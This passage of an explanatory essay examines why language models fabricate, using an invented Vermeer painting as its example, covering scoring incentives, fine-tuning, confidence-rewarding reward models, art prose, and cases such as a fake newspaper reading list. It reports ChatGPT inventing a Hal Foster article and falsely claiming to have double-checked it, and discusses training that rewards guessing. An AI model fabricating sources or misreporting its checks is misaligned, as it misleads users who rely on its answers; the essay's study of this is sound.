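Even then, right-or-wrong grading can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model fails to recognize 100 titles in a test, ten of them invented. Each correct answer earns one point, and the only correct answer for an invented title is that the work doesn't exist. If the model guesses every time and is right about 5% of the real works, it earns 4.5 points on average. If it denies that any of the works exist, it earns ten points, although 90 of its denials are false. If it replies that it doesn't recognize the titles, it earns nothing.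 With three points deducted for each wrong answer, the totals become −282 for guessing, −260 for denying and zero for abstaining. To encourage models to abstain when they don't recognize a title, a test therefore needs both invented titles and a penalty for errors.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

A benchmark score affects a model only if developers use it, whether as a reward in training or as a reason to choose one version over another. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and Kalai and colleagues reply that developers in practice optimize scores throughout their work, including when they select data and algorithms. That is plausible, but the experiment with four models shows only that accuracy scores would discourage a safeguard, not that any developer rejected one for that reason. The incentive is evidently not decisive, since OpenAI released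 a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and lost two points of accuracy.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers without separating them experimentally. The model may be unable to recall a fact, or training may have rewarded it for not abstaining. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply to each would differ. The paper presents this test as a complement to the theory rather than a correction.

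For artworks, such a test could pair *The Glass Merchant* with a real but obscure painting that the model had learned nothing about. If post-training changed how often the model described these works without improving its knowledge of art, that would be evidence of an incentive.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The experiments in the *Nature* version partly address this, but they test scoring rules, not the singleton theorem. For the theorem, the *Nature* paper cites a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns, which it says largely corroborates the relationship between fabrication, the singleton rate and calibration.

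OpenAI says that fabrication is not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues, however, that eliminating fabrication this way always makes a model less useful, and that even a well-calibrated model may have to abstain very often to be reliable. A model that assigns every answer a 60% chance of being right, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answered only when it was at least 75% confident, it would never answer.

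The paper adds that many claimed reductions in fabrication come with a loss of correct answers. It asks developers to show that a new method gives more useful answers at the same error rate. That is a fair demand, and the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested would not obviously meet it. But their argument about incentives requires only that abstention be worth more than the zero it usually gets, even if some correct answers are lost.

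### Fine-tuning on facts the model has not learned

The scoring of tests and the examples used in post-training can both affect whether a model declines to answer. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with sample answers. If those answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, fine-tuning might teach it to state things it has no basis for. Two studies from 2024 tested versions of this idea.

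Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 many factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly over repeated attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different numbers of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts considerably more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it made more errors on other questions, roughly in proportion to how many of those facts it had learned. Stopping the fine-tuning early therefore avoided much of this increase in errors. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that fabrication can fall at first and rise later.

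In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. When they changed those training answers to "I don't know", the model became more likely to give that answer to unfamiliar test questions.

The result from Kang and colleagues bears more directly on invented artworks. If a model is fine-tuned on short, confident essays that answer questions about obscure paintings, it may learn to write one whenever it does not recognize a title, including *The Glass Merchant*. Neither study used nonexistent paintings, so this is an inference. Both also used models that developers have long since replaced.

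Developers soon began to fit the training examples to a model's existing knowledge. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta cited Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Its researchers generated questions from passages in the pretraining text and had the model answer each one several times. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they trained the model to decline. OpenAI followed a similar principle when it trained GPT-5 to report that an image was missing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline by default, which also suggests that post-training can make abstention the normal reply to an unfamiliar name.

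### Where the confident tone comes from

A model can fabricate details without sounding confident. It could invent a date for *The Glass Merchant* and add that the date was a pure guess. The *Nature* paper similarly notes that, on tests that ask models to state their confidence, a model that got every answer wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

The descriptions probably sound confident partly because catalogue entries leave little room for doubt. Grading may add to this confidence. A test that asks for a date gives a point for "September 30" if it is correct but may give none for "sometime in autumn", so a model gains by being specific.

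Human raters also push models towards confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in answers written to sound more assertive. It also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against answers that express uncertainty in the human preference data that developers use in post-training.

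Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model can learn to score them higher. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) tested this by adding statements of high or low confidence to answers. The reward models studied tended to give higher scores to answers with high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists rewards for confidence and length among the reasons a model might learn to write detailed fabrications.

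Training on human feedback does not always increase fabrication. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognize a familiar myth and mark it down, but it is much harder for them to catch an invented provenance for a minor painting without looking it up.

A chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, gives some direct evidence of the effect of post-training. It compares the probabilities the model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely after pretraining and noticeably less well after reinforcement learning. However, the chart covers probabilities for the letters A to D, not the wording of an essay.

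Later training has made some models abstain far more, as the SimpleQA figures show, but it had not removed the overconfidence by early 2026. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how the test penalized errors, the models generally abstained more as the penalty rose. But at the two highest penalties, equivalent to losing three and nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

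More frequent abstention is also weak evidence that the remaining answers are correct. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the SimpleQA questions and got 26% of all the questions wrong, so more than half of its answers were false.

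## Why the essay convinces a casual reader

Someone with a passing interest in Vermeer may know that he was Dutch, that he painted quiet rooms with light coming from one side, and that he liked blue. The paragraph about *The Glass Merchant* matches all of this, so such a reader finds it *plausible*, meaning that it fits what they already believe.

The same statement can be plausible to one person and not to another, whether or not it is true. The story of Rauschenberg's tyre print is true, but someone who had never heard of him could easily take it for a joke. The paragraph about Vermeer is false but sounds much more reasonable.

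Plausibility is also different from persuasive style. Most people would accept a bare entry such as "Vermeer, *The Glass Merchant*, oil on canvas, c. 1662–64", though it has almost no style. An elegant essay on Vermeer's years in Mexico would convince hardly anyone who knew where he lived. Style can still add some plausibility, because readers also have beliefs about how experts write and find prose that matches those beliefs more believable.

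Language models are good at writing text about Vermeer that casual readers find plausible, because those readers probably got most of their ideas about him from the same kinds of writing the models learned from.

### Descriptions without an object

Writers described imaginary artworks long before computers existed. Describing an artwork in words is called *ekphrasis*, a term Heffernan applies in *Museum of Words* to both real and imaginary works. The word had a wider sense in ancient rhetoric. *Becker, Shield of Achilles* (1995), a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, traces the narrower modern sense mainly to Friedländer's 1912 survey of ancient writing on art. The poet and critic John Hollander called descriptions of purely imaginary artworks *notional ekphrasis*.

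According to Ad Fontes' *The Paradox of Ekphrasis*, the earliest ekphrasis in European literature describes an imaginary object, the shield of Achilles. In Book 18 of the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus forges the shield, and Homer describes its pictures in about 130 lines. They include a wedding, a lawsuit, a siege, a harvest and a dance. Nobody has ever found such a shield, but the passage works without one. Squire (2013) argues that the passage gave later Greek and Roman writers their model for relating words to images, and also examines how ancient artists responded to it.

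A description like this succeeds as writing if it is vivid and its parts fit together. It can even include things no picture could show. Ad Fontes points out that such descriptions add motion to static scenes and sound to silent ones. The paragraph on *The Glass Merchant* similarly adds a small story. A painting can show a woman looking at a man with a goblet, but "waits for his verdict" is the writer's addition. Descriptions of real paintings often add small stories too, so a reader has no reason to find one suspicious.

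However, Homer's audience knew they were listening to a poem. Someone who asks ChatGPT a factual question gets a description of an imaginary object written like a museum label, with nothing to mark it as fiction.

### The language of art writing

Writing about art has habits that make a text sound expert whatever its content. In *International Art English*, Rule and Levine (2012) tried to describe these habits by counting words and phrases. They compared every announcement that e-flux, a mailing service for contemporary-art events, had sent since 1999 with the British National Corpus, which contains 100 million words of British English. The phrase "the real" occurred 2,148 times per million words in the announcements and 12 times per million in the British corpus.

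Rule and Levine also list habits of grammar. Writers turn adjectives into nouns, so that "visual" becomes "visuality". They pair similar terms, as in "internal psychology and external reality", open sentences with a dependent clause, and prefer spatial metaphors that are hard to picture. Rule and Levine trace much of this to the journal *October*, founded in 1976. Its editors translated French theory and wrote in a style that resembled the translations, and later writers copied the style without the theory.

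They argue that reading such prose for its literal content is often a mistake, because the style marks the writer as worth listening to in the art world. In one of their examples, a guide to a student exhibition stated fairly plainly that making objects allows an artist to control the past and present. The plain wording made the claim easier to understand, and easier to laugh at, than a more convoluted sentence would have.

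The essay provoked two replies in e-flux's own journal. Steyerl (2013), in *International Disco Latin*, objected that press releases are the lowest form of art writing, usually written by overworked and underpaid assistants, and that Rule and Levine had not examined the authoritative kind. She also asked why an art student in Skopje should use English words as often as the British do. Rosler (2013), in *English and All That*, called the press release a long piece of advertising copy and compared its vocabulary to the adjectives on a restaurant menu. Steyerl discloses that she had written extensively for the journal, but she is right that the counts cover publicity for contemporary art, not art criticism in general. That matters less for casual readers, who have probably seen more gallery publicity than scholarship.

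Rosler also describes the American comedian Irwin Corey, who gave speeches of nonsense that sounded scholarly. In some of his "experiments", the organizers of professional conferences presented him as a genuine keynote speaker, and audiences rated him highly without realizing that he was talking nonsense about their own field. Rosler's anecdote includes no figures, but it suggests that experts can also be fooled by the right vocabulary.

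Only the last sentence of the paragraph on *The Glass Merchant*, about vanity and Delft's trade with Venice, resembles gallery prose. The rest follows the more sober format of a catalogue entry, which can be just as convincing. The "c." before the date and the "probably" before the Amsterdam sale suggest that somebody studied documents and claimed no more than they supported, but the sale is invented and there were no documents to study.

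### An experiment with titles

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, tested whether empty but impressive words change how people see a picture. They built on *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, in which Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) showed people grammatical sentences made of randomly arranged buzzwords. Turpin and colleagues took titles such as *The Deaf Echo* and *Evolving Model of Dreams* from a website that strings together words common in the art world.

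Their participants were 818 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada, who each took part in one of four studies for course credit. In each of the first three studies, students rated the profundity of 142 abstract images, shown in random order, from 1 to 5. The first study had 200 students and used images made with semi-random drawing programs, about half of them with a title. The second had 218 students and added mundane titles, such as *Canvas 8*, to check whether any title would have the same effect. The third had 200 students, and half of its images were real works from the website of the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

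| Images | Pseudo-profound title | Mundane title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, computer-generated | 2.60 | not used | 2.31 |
| Study 2, computer-generated | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Study 3, computer-generated | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| Study 3, by artists | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

Pseudo-profound titles raised the ratings each time, while mundane titles made no clear difference. Compared with no title, pseudo-profound titles raised ratings by 0.43 standard deviations in the first study and 0.55 in the second, which psychologists would usually call a small to medium effect. The increase was never more than 0.4 points. The picture mattered more than the title. In the third study, artists' untitled works still scored well above computer-generated images with pseudo-profound titles.

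In the fourth study, another 200 students rated sentences without pictures. Thirty sentences came from the random generators. Another thirty came from exhibition descriptions, essays and similar sources, and each had at least one of the features Rule and Levine describe. Students who found the random sentences profound tended to find the art sentences profound too, with a correlation of 0.69. Ratings of the art sentences had almost no correlation with ratings of ordinary motivational quotations (0.03), so the result is not simply due to some students rating everything highly.

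Turpin and colleagues conclude that the students perceived the two kinds of sentence as similar or the same. The correlation supports only the weaker claim that the same people tend to be impressed by both. On average, the students rated the random sentences somewhat higher (3.07) than the art sentences (2.81). A research assistant had picked the art sentences for features that random profundities share, so they are not a fair sample of art writing. *Dazzled and Confused*, a thesis on the same subject, found that the best predictor of whether people accept such statements is how beautiful they find them.

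None of these students had to decide whether a claim was true or whether a work existed, and in the first three studies they were looking at a picture. The results help explain why the closing remark about vanity might make *The Glass Merchant* seem deeper, but they don't show that the remark would make anyone believe the painting exists. Turpin and colleagues expect a smaller effect with representational art, such as Vermeer's, and leave open whether art experts would respond the same way.

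### Fluency and detail as signs of truth

Most research on whether fluent or detailed statements seem truer is not about art. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. The experiment changed only the colour of the letters, so it is weak evidence about the effect of well-written prose. In the study by Hosking and his co-authors, human raters overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. Their situation was closer to that of someone reading ChatGPT.

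In 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus tested the effect of detail by giving mock jurors accounts of a robbery and murder. Trivial details in a witness's testimony tended to make it more influential, apparently because jurors took them as a sign of a good memory. A reader could similarly take the dots of lead-tin yellow as a sign that the writer had looked closely at the canvas.

Turpin and colleagues summarize two studies suggesting that irrelevant technical detail can have a similar effect. Weisberg and others (2008) found that readers were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that included irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were poor. Eriksson (2012) added a meaningless mathematical formula to summaries of scientific papers. People with graduate degrees in fields such as education and the humanities rated the papers more highly with the formula,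 but experts in mathematics did not.

Each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. The best-known demonstration is from 1983, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B,

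P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

Ultramarine suits Vermeer, just as feminism suits the description of Linda. "Vermeer painted this picture, and it passed through the Amsterdam sale of 1696" may well sound more probable than "Vermeer painted this picture", although adding a detail cannot make a claim more probable.

Trusting detail is still a sensible habit with most writing about art, since people seldom go to the trouble of compiling a date, a list of pigments and a sale for a painting that doesn't exist. How much an essay should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often such essays appear for real works:

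odds after reading = odds before reading × P(essay | work exists) / P(essay | work does not exist)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that *The Glass Merchant* exists, and that scholars are 200 times as likely to write an entry like this for a real painting as for an imaginary one. Finding the entry in a museum catalogue then raises the probability that the painting exists to 200/201, or 99.5%. Now suppose ChatGPT writes such an entry for 95% of real titles and 60% of invented ones. It is then only about 1.6 times as likely to write the entry for a real painting, so the same words raise the probability to only about 61%. These numbers are invented, but they show how badly a reader can misjudge an essay by treating ChatGPT as a catalogue.

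### A review by someone who never went

*Don't believe your eyes* (2023), an editorial in *The Burlington Magazine*, a leading art history journal, opens with a review of a display of fakes at the Courtauld Gallery in London. The reviewer recalls enjoying the visit and praises the thoughtful selection, which ranges from the Renaissance to modern times. The next paragraph reveals that ChatGPT wrote the review and made up the visit, although the display was real.

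The extract doesn't mention any artist or individual work. Unlike the paragraph on *The Glass Merchant*, it is plausible because it is vague, and most of it would fit almost any exhibition of forgeries.

The editors compare ChatGPT's method to that of a clever forger, who blends motifs from existing works instead of inventing from scratch. Two of the fakes on display were made this way. A supposed Goya drawing combines motifs from one of his albums in the Prado, and a *Virgin and Child* from the 1920s, by the Sienese forger Umberto Giunti, combines parts of several Botticellis. A collector bequeathed the *Virgin and Child* to the Courtauld in 1947 as genuine.

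The art historian Kenneth Clark doubted Giunti's painting because the Virgin looked to him like a 1920s film star. As the editors observe, few people today would notice the resemblance, since they know Botticelli's faces better than those of silent-film actresses. Giunti had painted what his contemporaries expected of Botticelli, and what looks wrong in it depends on what the viewer knows.

The comparison with forgery works well for borrowed details, but less well for arbitrary ones such as inventory numbers. A forger also leaves behind an object that can be tested. Technical analysis exposed Giunti's panel, but there is no canvas of *The Glass Merchant* to examine. ChatGPT also did not always invent details. When the editors asked it for a provenance for Giunti's painting, it recommended contacting the gallery. They judged that ChatGPT had "some way to go" before it was likely to deceive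 their mostly specialist readers, but expected it to reach that point soon.

### Ten books that nobody wrote

Plausible descriptions can reach newspaper readers before anyone checks them. On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried *Heat Index*, a 64-page summer guide that recommended 15 books by 15 real authors. CBS News, in *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*, names all 15 books and reports that ten do not exist. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* also counts only five real titles.

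The invented books suited the writers they were attributed to. The summer reading list credited Isabel Allende with *Tidewater Dreams*, a family saga with magical realism and environmental activism. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* quotes the blurb for Andy Weir's *The Last Algorithm*, "another science-driven thriller" in which a programmer discovers that an AI system has become conscious. A reader who remembered Allende for *The House of the Spirits* or Weir for *The Martian* would have found these believable.

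A quick search might not have helped with every title. The list credited Brit Bennett with *Hurricane Season*, the title of a real novel by Fernanda Melchor. An admirer of Rebecca Makkai could have caught a mistake in one blurb, which presented *Boiling Point* as her follow-up to *The Great Believers*. CBS News points out that the actual follow-up was *I Have Some Questions for You*, from 2023.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, took responsibility for the list and admitted that he had not checked it. PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* reports that he used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the blurbs may not be ChatGPT's. He was working for King Features, which sells comics, columns and other content to newspapers. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that the company had a strict policy against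 creating material with AI and that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it.

Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the newspaper's circulation department bought the supplement, trusting that King Features had edited it to the paper's own standards. According to a spokesman whom Willison (2025) cites, the *Sun-Times*' owner did not review the supplement and had not usually reviewed such inserts. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) adds that the cover carried the newspaper's name and did not show that the content came from outside. To readers, the blurbs therefore appeared to have the backing of the newspaper's editorial staff, who had never read them.

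*The Philadelphia Inquirer* had already run the supplement on 15 May. On the evening of 19 May, a book blogger called Tina posted a photograph of the Chicago list and wrote that many of the titles were fake. The news spread the next morning. When Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the *Sun-Times*' owner, first saw a photograph of the list, she thought the picture itself was a joke made with AI.

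Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes the writer Dan Sinker, who concluded from the two-day delay in Chicago that the readers didn't care either. The delay is weak evidence that they believed the list, since many may never have opened the supplement and others may have skimmed a blurb without considering whether the book existed. But a casual reader of ChatGPT's essays may read no more closely, and a false description can go unnoticed simply because nothing in it makes the reader stop.

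### What Nat Tate's friends added

William Boyd's 1998 hoax had some of the same features, but he deliberately arranged the endorsements. According to the blog timboucher.ca, the event took place at Jeff Koons's New York studio on the eve of April Fools' Day. David Bowie supported the book, and Gore Vidal, who was in on the joke, praised it on the jacket. The painter's name combined the names of the National Gallery and the Tate Gallery.

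Guests who had never heard of Nat Tate were faced with a printed biography, a famous advocate and a roomful of people who seemed to accept that he was real. Many would have blamed their own ignorance for not knowing him. Nobody surveyed the guests, so it is unclear how many believed in Tate and how many were being polite.

Social endorsement had also helped an earlier invented painter. In 1929, a group of friends exhibited the work of "Bruno Hat" at the socialite Bryan Guinness's house in London. Evelyn Waugh wrote the catalogue introduction under a false name, and Guinness's brother-in-law attended disguised as the artist.

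When someone reads the essay in ChatGPT, no celebrity or political party endorses it, so whether they believe it depends mainly on its wording and their general trust in the program. Endorsement can come later, when a person copies the essay into a lecture or a newspaper prints it.

### A real Monet with a false label

People can also reason confidently from a false premise. In May 2026, the anonymous artist SHL0MS posted a cropped image of one of Monet's *Water Lilies* (c. 1915, Neue Pinakothek, Munich) on X and claimed that he had generated it with AI in Monet's style. He added the site's "Made with AI" label and asked people to describe, in as much detail as possible, what made it inferior to a real Monet.

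*6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects the replies. One critic saw an "incoherent muddle of inconsistently saturated greens". Another wrote more than 700 words on the picture's faults. Several people deleted their comments after SHL0MS revealed that the painting was a real Monet.

The request presupposed that the picture was inferior, just as "What does the lighting in *The Glass Merchant* convey?" presupposes that the painting exists. The critics accepted the premise and found details to support it. Their error is harder to excuse than that of a language model without search, because they could look at the picture, although a crop on a screen is a poor substitute for a large canvas.

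The replies cannot show how common this reaction was, because people chose whether to answer and the caption asked only for faults. Anyone who thought the picture looked like a good Monet had little reason to reply. The 6.7 million in the headline is presumably the number of views, not the number of people fooled. A 2024 study by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto, which Lichtenberg also cites, provides better evidence. Participants could not consistently tell AI-made images from human ones, but were biased against the images they believed to be AI-made.

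A few people rejected the premise. The painter Kendric Tonn defended the picture's depth and called it a very credible Monet, though not a first-rate one. The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognized it as a detail of a real late work because its brushstrokes resembled those of Monet's *Agapanthus* in the Museum of Modern Art.

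## What a knowledgeable reader checks

Marraccini could compare the Monet with a painting she knew, but an essay on *The Glass Merchant* comes with no picture. A reader who doubts the essay has to check its claims against what scholars know about Vermeer, then look for the painting in records of his work. In early 2023, an art critic checked a nonexistent scholarly article in much the same way.

### The essay Hal Foster did not write

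Naomi Rea, a journalist at Artnet, was looking for good writing on "category collapse" in contemporary art. ChatGPT gave her four articles, each with a journal, a volume, page numbers and a one-sentence summary. One was "The Case Against Art History" by the critic Hal Foster, supposedly from a 1992 issue of *October*. When Rea asked for a longer summary, ChatGPT wrote four paragraphs in which Foster criticized art history for relying on visual analysis and categories, and argued that it should borrow from sociology, anthropology and cultural studies.

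Rea asked her colleague Ben Davis whether he had heard of the essay. Davis (2023) reports in *We Asked ChatGPT About Art Theory* that he looked it up and found nothing. The four authors were real, but ChatGPT had made up all four articles. When Rea let it try again, ChatGPT apologized and said the essay was in *Recodings*, Foster's 1985 book, which was also false. When she objected again, ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked and said the essay was in *October* after all. Davis wrote to Foster, who confirmed that the essay was fake.

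Davis admits that the summary sounded convincing at first. When he reread it, he noticed that it described only the general outlook of a social history of art. He also points out that a reader could easily excuse this generality, since an idea that sounds routine in 2023 might have been new in 1992. A reader needs some knowledge of the field to think of that excuse, so expertise can also help someone explain away a fabrication.

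Rereading gave Davis reason to suspect the abstract, but real abstracts can be just as general. The failed search was better evidence, and Foster's reply settled the matter. A reader checking the paragraph on *The Glass Merchant* can't ask Vermeer and has to rely on records.

### The paragraph on *The Glass Merchant*, claim by claim

The table follows the order of the constructed paragraph. Some of the paragraph's claims would fit almost any Vermeer, while others are specific enough that a record could contradict them.

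| Sentence | Claim | Would it fit other Vermeers? | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vermeer painted a picture called *The Glass Merchant* | No | A full catalogue of his work |
| 1 | Oil on canvas, c. 1662–64 | Yes, nearly all are on canvas and the date is mid-career | A technical study or a dated document |
| 2 | Window at the left, carpet-covered table, young woman | Yes, several | Nothing, without the picture |
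| 2 | A dealer holds a goblet up to the light | No | A list of his subjects |
| 3 | Ultramarine and lead-tin yellow | Yes | Analysis of the paint |
| 4 | The Amsterdam sale of 1696 | Yes, up to 21 | The sale catalogue |
| 4 | A private collection in The Hague | Yes | Very little, without an owner or a year |
| 5 | A symbol of vanity and of trade with Venice | Vanity would, Venice would not | Very little, without a scholar's name |

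The date looks precise but would be hard to refute even for a real Vermeer. Vermeer dated very few of his pictures, and the dates in the table of his works on the website Essential Vermeer are averages of four scholars' estimates.

A reader can usually trace a genuine account of the pigments to a report that records who examined the paint and where the picture was at the time. The last sentence mentions "scholars" but gives no name or article to look up.

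A knowledgeable reader would first check the title, the dealer and the 1696 sale. With the right books, they could check all three in a few minutes.

### Changing the title

A reader can quickly find the general claims by changing the title and checking which sentences still fit. If the painting becomes *The Pearl Merchant*, the dealer can hold a pearl up to the same window while the same young woman waits. The medium, the date, the ultramarine, the sale and the collection in The Hague need no change. The yellow dots on the rims would have to be removed, but pearls could symbolize vanity as well as glass does.

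Facts about a real painting become false under this substitution. *The Milkmaid* measures 45.5 by 41 centimetres, hangs in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam under inventory number SK-A-2344, and sold for 175 guilders as lot 2 in the 1696 sale. None of these statements is true of *The Lacemaker*.

The summary Rea received does badly on the test because another theorist from *October*, such as Rosalind Krauss, could replace Foster without any other change. In the Gould paragraph, Schumann's *Kreisleriana* could replace the Ballades if the writer also removed the reference to the G minor Ballade.

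The test measures how specific a text is, though, and a general statement can be true. The National Gallery of Art's *Johannes Vermeer*, a genuine catalogue, describes his pictures as "reflecting upon the timeless aspects of the human condition", which would suit hundreds of painters. An invented detail can also easily pass, since a made-up inventory number would fit no other Vermeer.

### Records of a painting

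A *catalogue raisonné* is the obvious place to look for *The Glass Merchant*, although the catalogues do not all agree on which paintings are Vermeer's. Bailey (2023), in *The hunt for as many as nine elusive Vermeer paintings continues*, counts 37 authenticated paintings, while Essential Vermeer's *How many Vermeers* counts 34 or perhaps 35. Specialists disagree about a few pictures, including *Girl with a Flute*. The National Gallery of Art in Washington stopped attributing it to Vermeer in 2022, just before lending it to the Rijksmuseum, which planned to hang it as genuine (The Art Newspaper, *New attributions broaden Johannes Vermeer canon ahead of major Amsterdam show*, 2022).

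These disputes are not evidence that *The Glass Merchant* exists. *Girl with a Flute* exists no matter who painted it, and scholars who reject the attribution still write about it.

Older catalogues need more care. Théophile Thoré-Bürger, the French critic who revived interest in Vermeer in the nineteenth century, compiled the first catalogue of Vermeer's work. According to Essential Vermeer's *Rediscovery and Oeuvre*, he correctly identified 24 paintings but also included more than 40 that later scholars rejected. A title in his list is therefore good evidence that a picture existed, but weaker evidence that Vermeer painted it.

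Searching by title alone can miss a real painting. The picture now called *Woman Holding a Balance* was called "a young lady weighing gold" in 1696, and a 1929 London exhibition showed *Diana and Her Companions* as "Diana at her Toilet". Essential Vermeer's *What is provenance?* notes that titles and attributions often change, and that a picture's size and description can help identify earlier references to it. A careful reader would look for any Vermeer of a man examining glass, whatever its title.

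A knowledgeable reader can also check exhibition records. Essential Vermeer's list, updated in March 2026, gives 34 exhibitions for *Diana and Her Companions* alone. A work can be well documented even when nobody can see it. Vermeer Centrum Delft's *The Mystery of Vermeer* recounts that thieves took *The Concert* from a Boston museum in 1990 and that it is still missing. The museum's records and photographs of the painting still exist.

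Few old pictures have an unbroken record of ownership, but a real provenance usually includes some names. In 1696 the silk merchant Isaac Rooleeuw bought *Woman Holding a Balance* for 155 guilders, and he also bought *The Milkmaid*. When he went bankrupt in 1701, an assessor made an inventory of his collection and officials sold the pictures. The sentence about *The Glass Merchant* in The Hague contains nothing an archivist could look for.

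Even if the essay had named an owner, a specialist would have wanted to see a document supporting the claim. For example, many Vermeer enthusiasts would have believed that Pieter van Ruijven, a wealthy Delft collector, commissioned *The Glass Merchant*, because most specialists believe that he and his wife, Maria de Knuijt, bought many of Vermeer's pictures. But the Leiden Collection's *Johannes Vermeer* points out that no commission from him is known.

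### Records of a recording

Gould's supposed album of Chopin's Ballades is easier to check, because the paragraph names a label, a city and a year. His discography lists no Chopin Ballades for Columbia Masterworks in 1967 or any other year. The Gould albums Columbia released in 1967 included Beethoven sonatas, Bach concertos and Canadian piano music.

Gould's recording of the Brahms Ballades shows what evidence a real album leaves. He recorded them on 8–10 February 1982 at RCA's Studio A in New York, and CBS Masterworks released them the following year as IM 37800. Library and Archives Canada has put eleven reels from the sessions online. The reels last just over five hours in total, though the four pieces take well under an hour to play. The library's Gould archive also includes letters, master tapes and other unedited session material. If Gould had made a Chopin album for a major label,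 similar evidence would probably survive.

A missing session date alone is weak evidence that a recording doesn't exist. For example, in a review of a genuine Sony reissue of Gould's Brahms, MusicWeb International complains that the company left out the recording details.

Gould did play some Chopin, so a search for both names will produce results. Library and Archives Canada lists radio broadcasts of the Third Sonata on 9 and 23 July 1970, and Sony issued a recording of it in 1995. Daniel Poulin writes in *Glenn Gould: Why I can't play Chopin* that Gould played impromptus, waltzes and études as a teenager. A home tape preserves only the end of one étude, Op. 10 No. 4.

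A search could find Gould's name next to the Ballades. In *Frédéric Chopin Edition, Vol. 1*, a review of the pianist Eugene Mursky, Distler asks whether readers have ever imagined these pieces in the style of Gould's Bach. Someone who only skimmed the search results might take this as confirmation that the album exists. If anything, it is slight evidence against the album, since Distler would have had less reason to ask readers to imagine this if Gould had released a recording of the Ballades.

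### What a missing record proves

Failing to find a work is strong evidence against it only if the record would probably have included it. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the work exists. Let *c* be the record's *coverage*, the chance that it would list the work if the work existed. If the record lists no invented works, then

P(exists | not listed) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

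Suppose a reader thinks each painting ChatGPT describes has a 30% chance of being real. Out of 1,000 such paintings, 300 would exist. A catalogue with 98% coverage would omit six of them and all 700 invented paintings, so only six of the 706 missing titles, or less than 1%, would be real. A catalogue with 50% coverage would omit 150 real paintings, so 150 of the 850 missing titles, or about 18%, would be real.

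| Coverage | Chance it exists if not listed, starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 92% | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| 74% | 10.0% | 37.8% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 53.8% |

The figures of 74% and 92% are based on counts of Vermeer's paintings. Bailey reports that about nine lost paintings appear in old records, and that Roelofs puts Vermeer's total output at between 45 and 50. If Vermeer painted 50, a list of the 37 surviving paintings covers 74% of his work, and a list that adds the nine lost ones covers 92%.

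But both figures are too low for *The Glass Merchant*. The paragraph implies that the picture was in The Hague in the nineteenth century, that someone identified its pigments and that scholars have interpreted it. Modern catalogues would include nearly every Vermeer with that kind of history, because the people who study such pictures write the catalogues or correspond with those who do. The more documented history an essay gives a painting, the stronger the evidence from its absence in the records that it does not exist.

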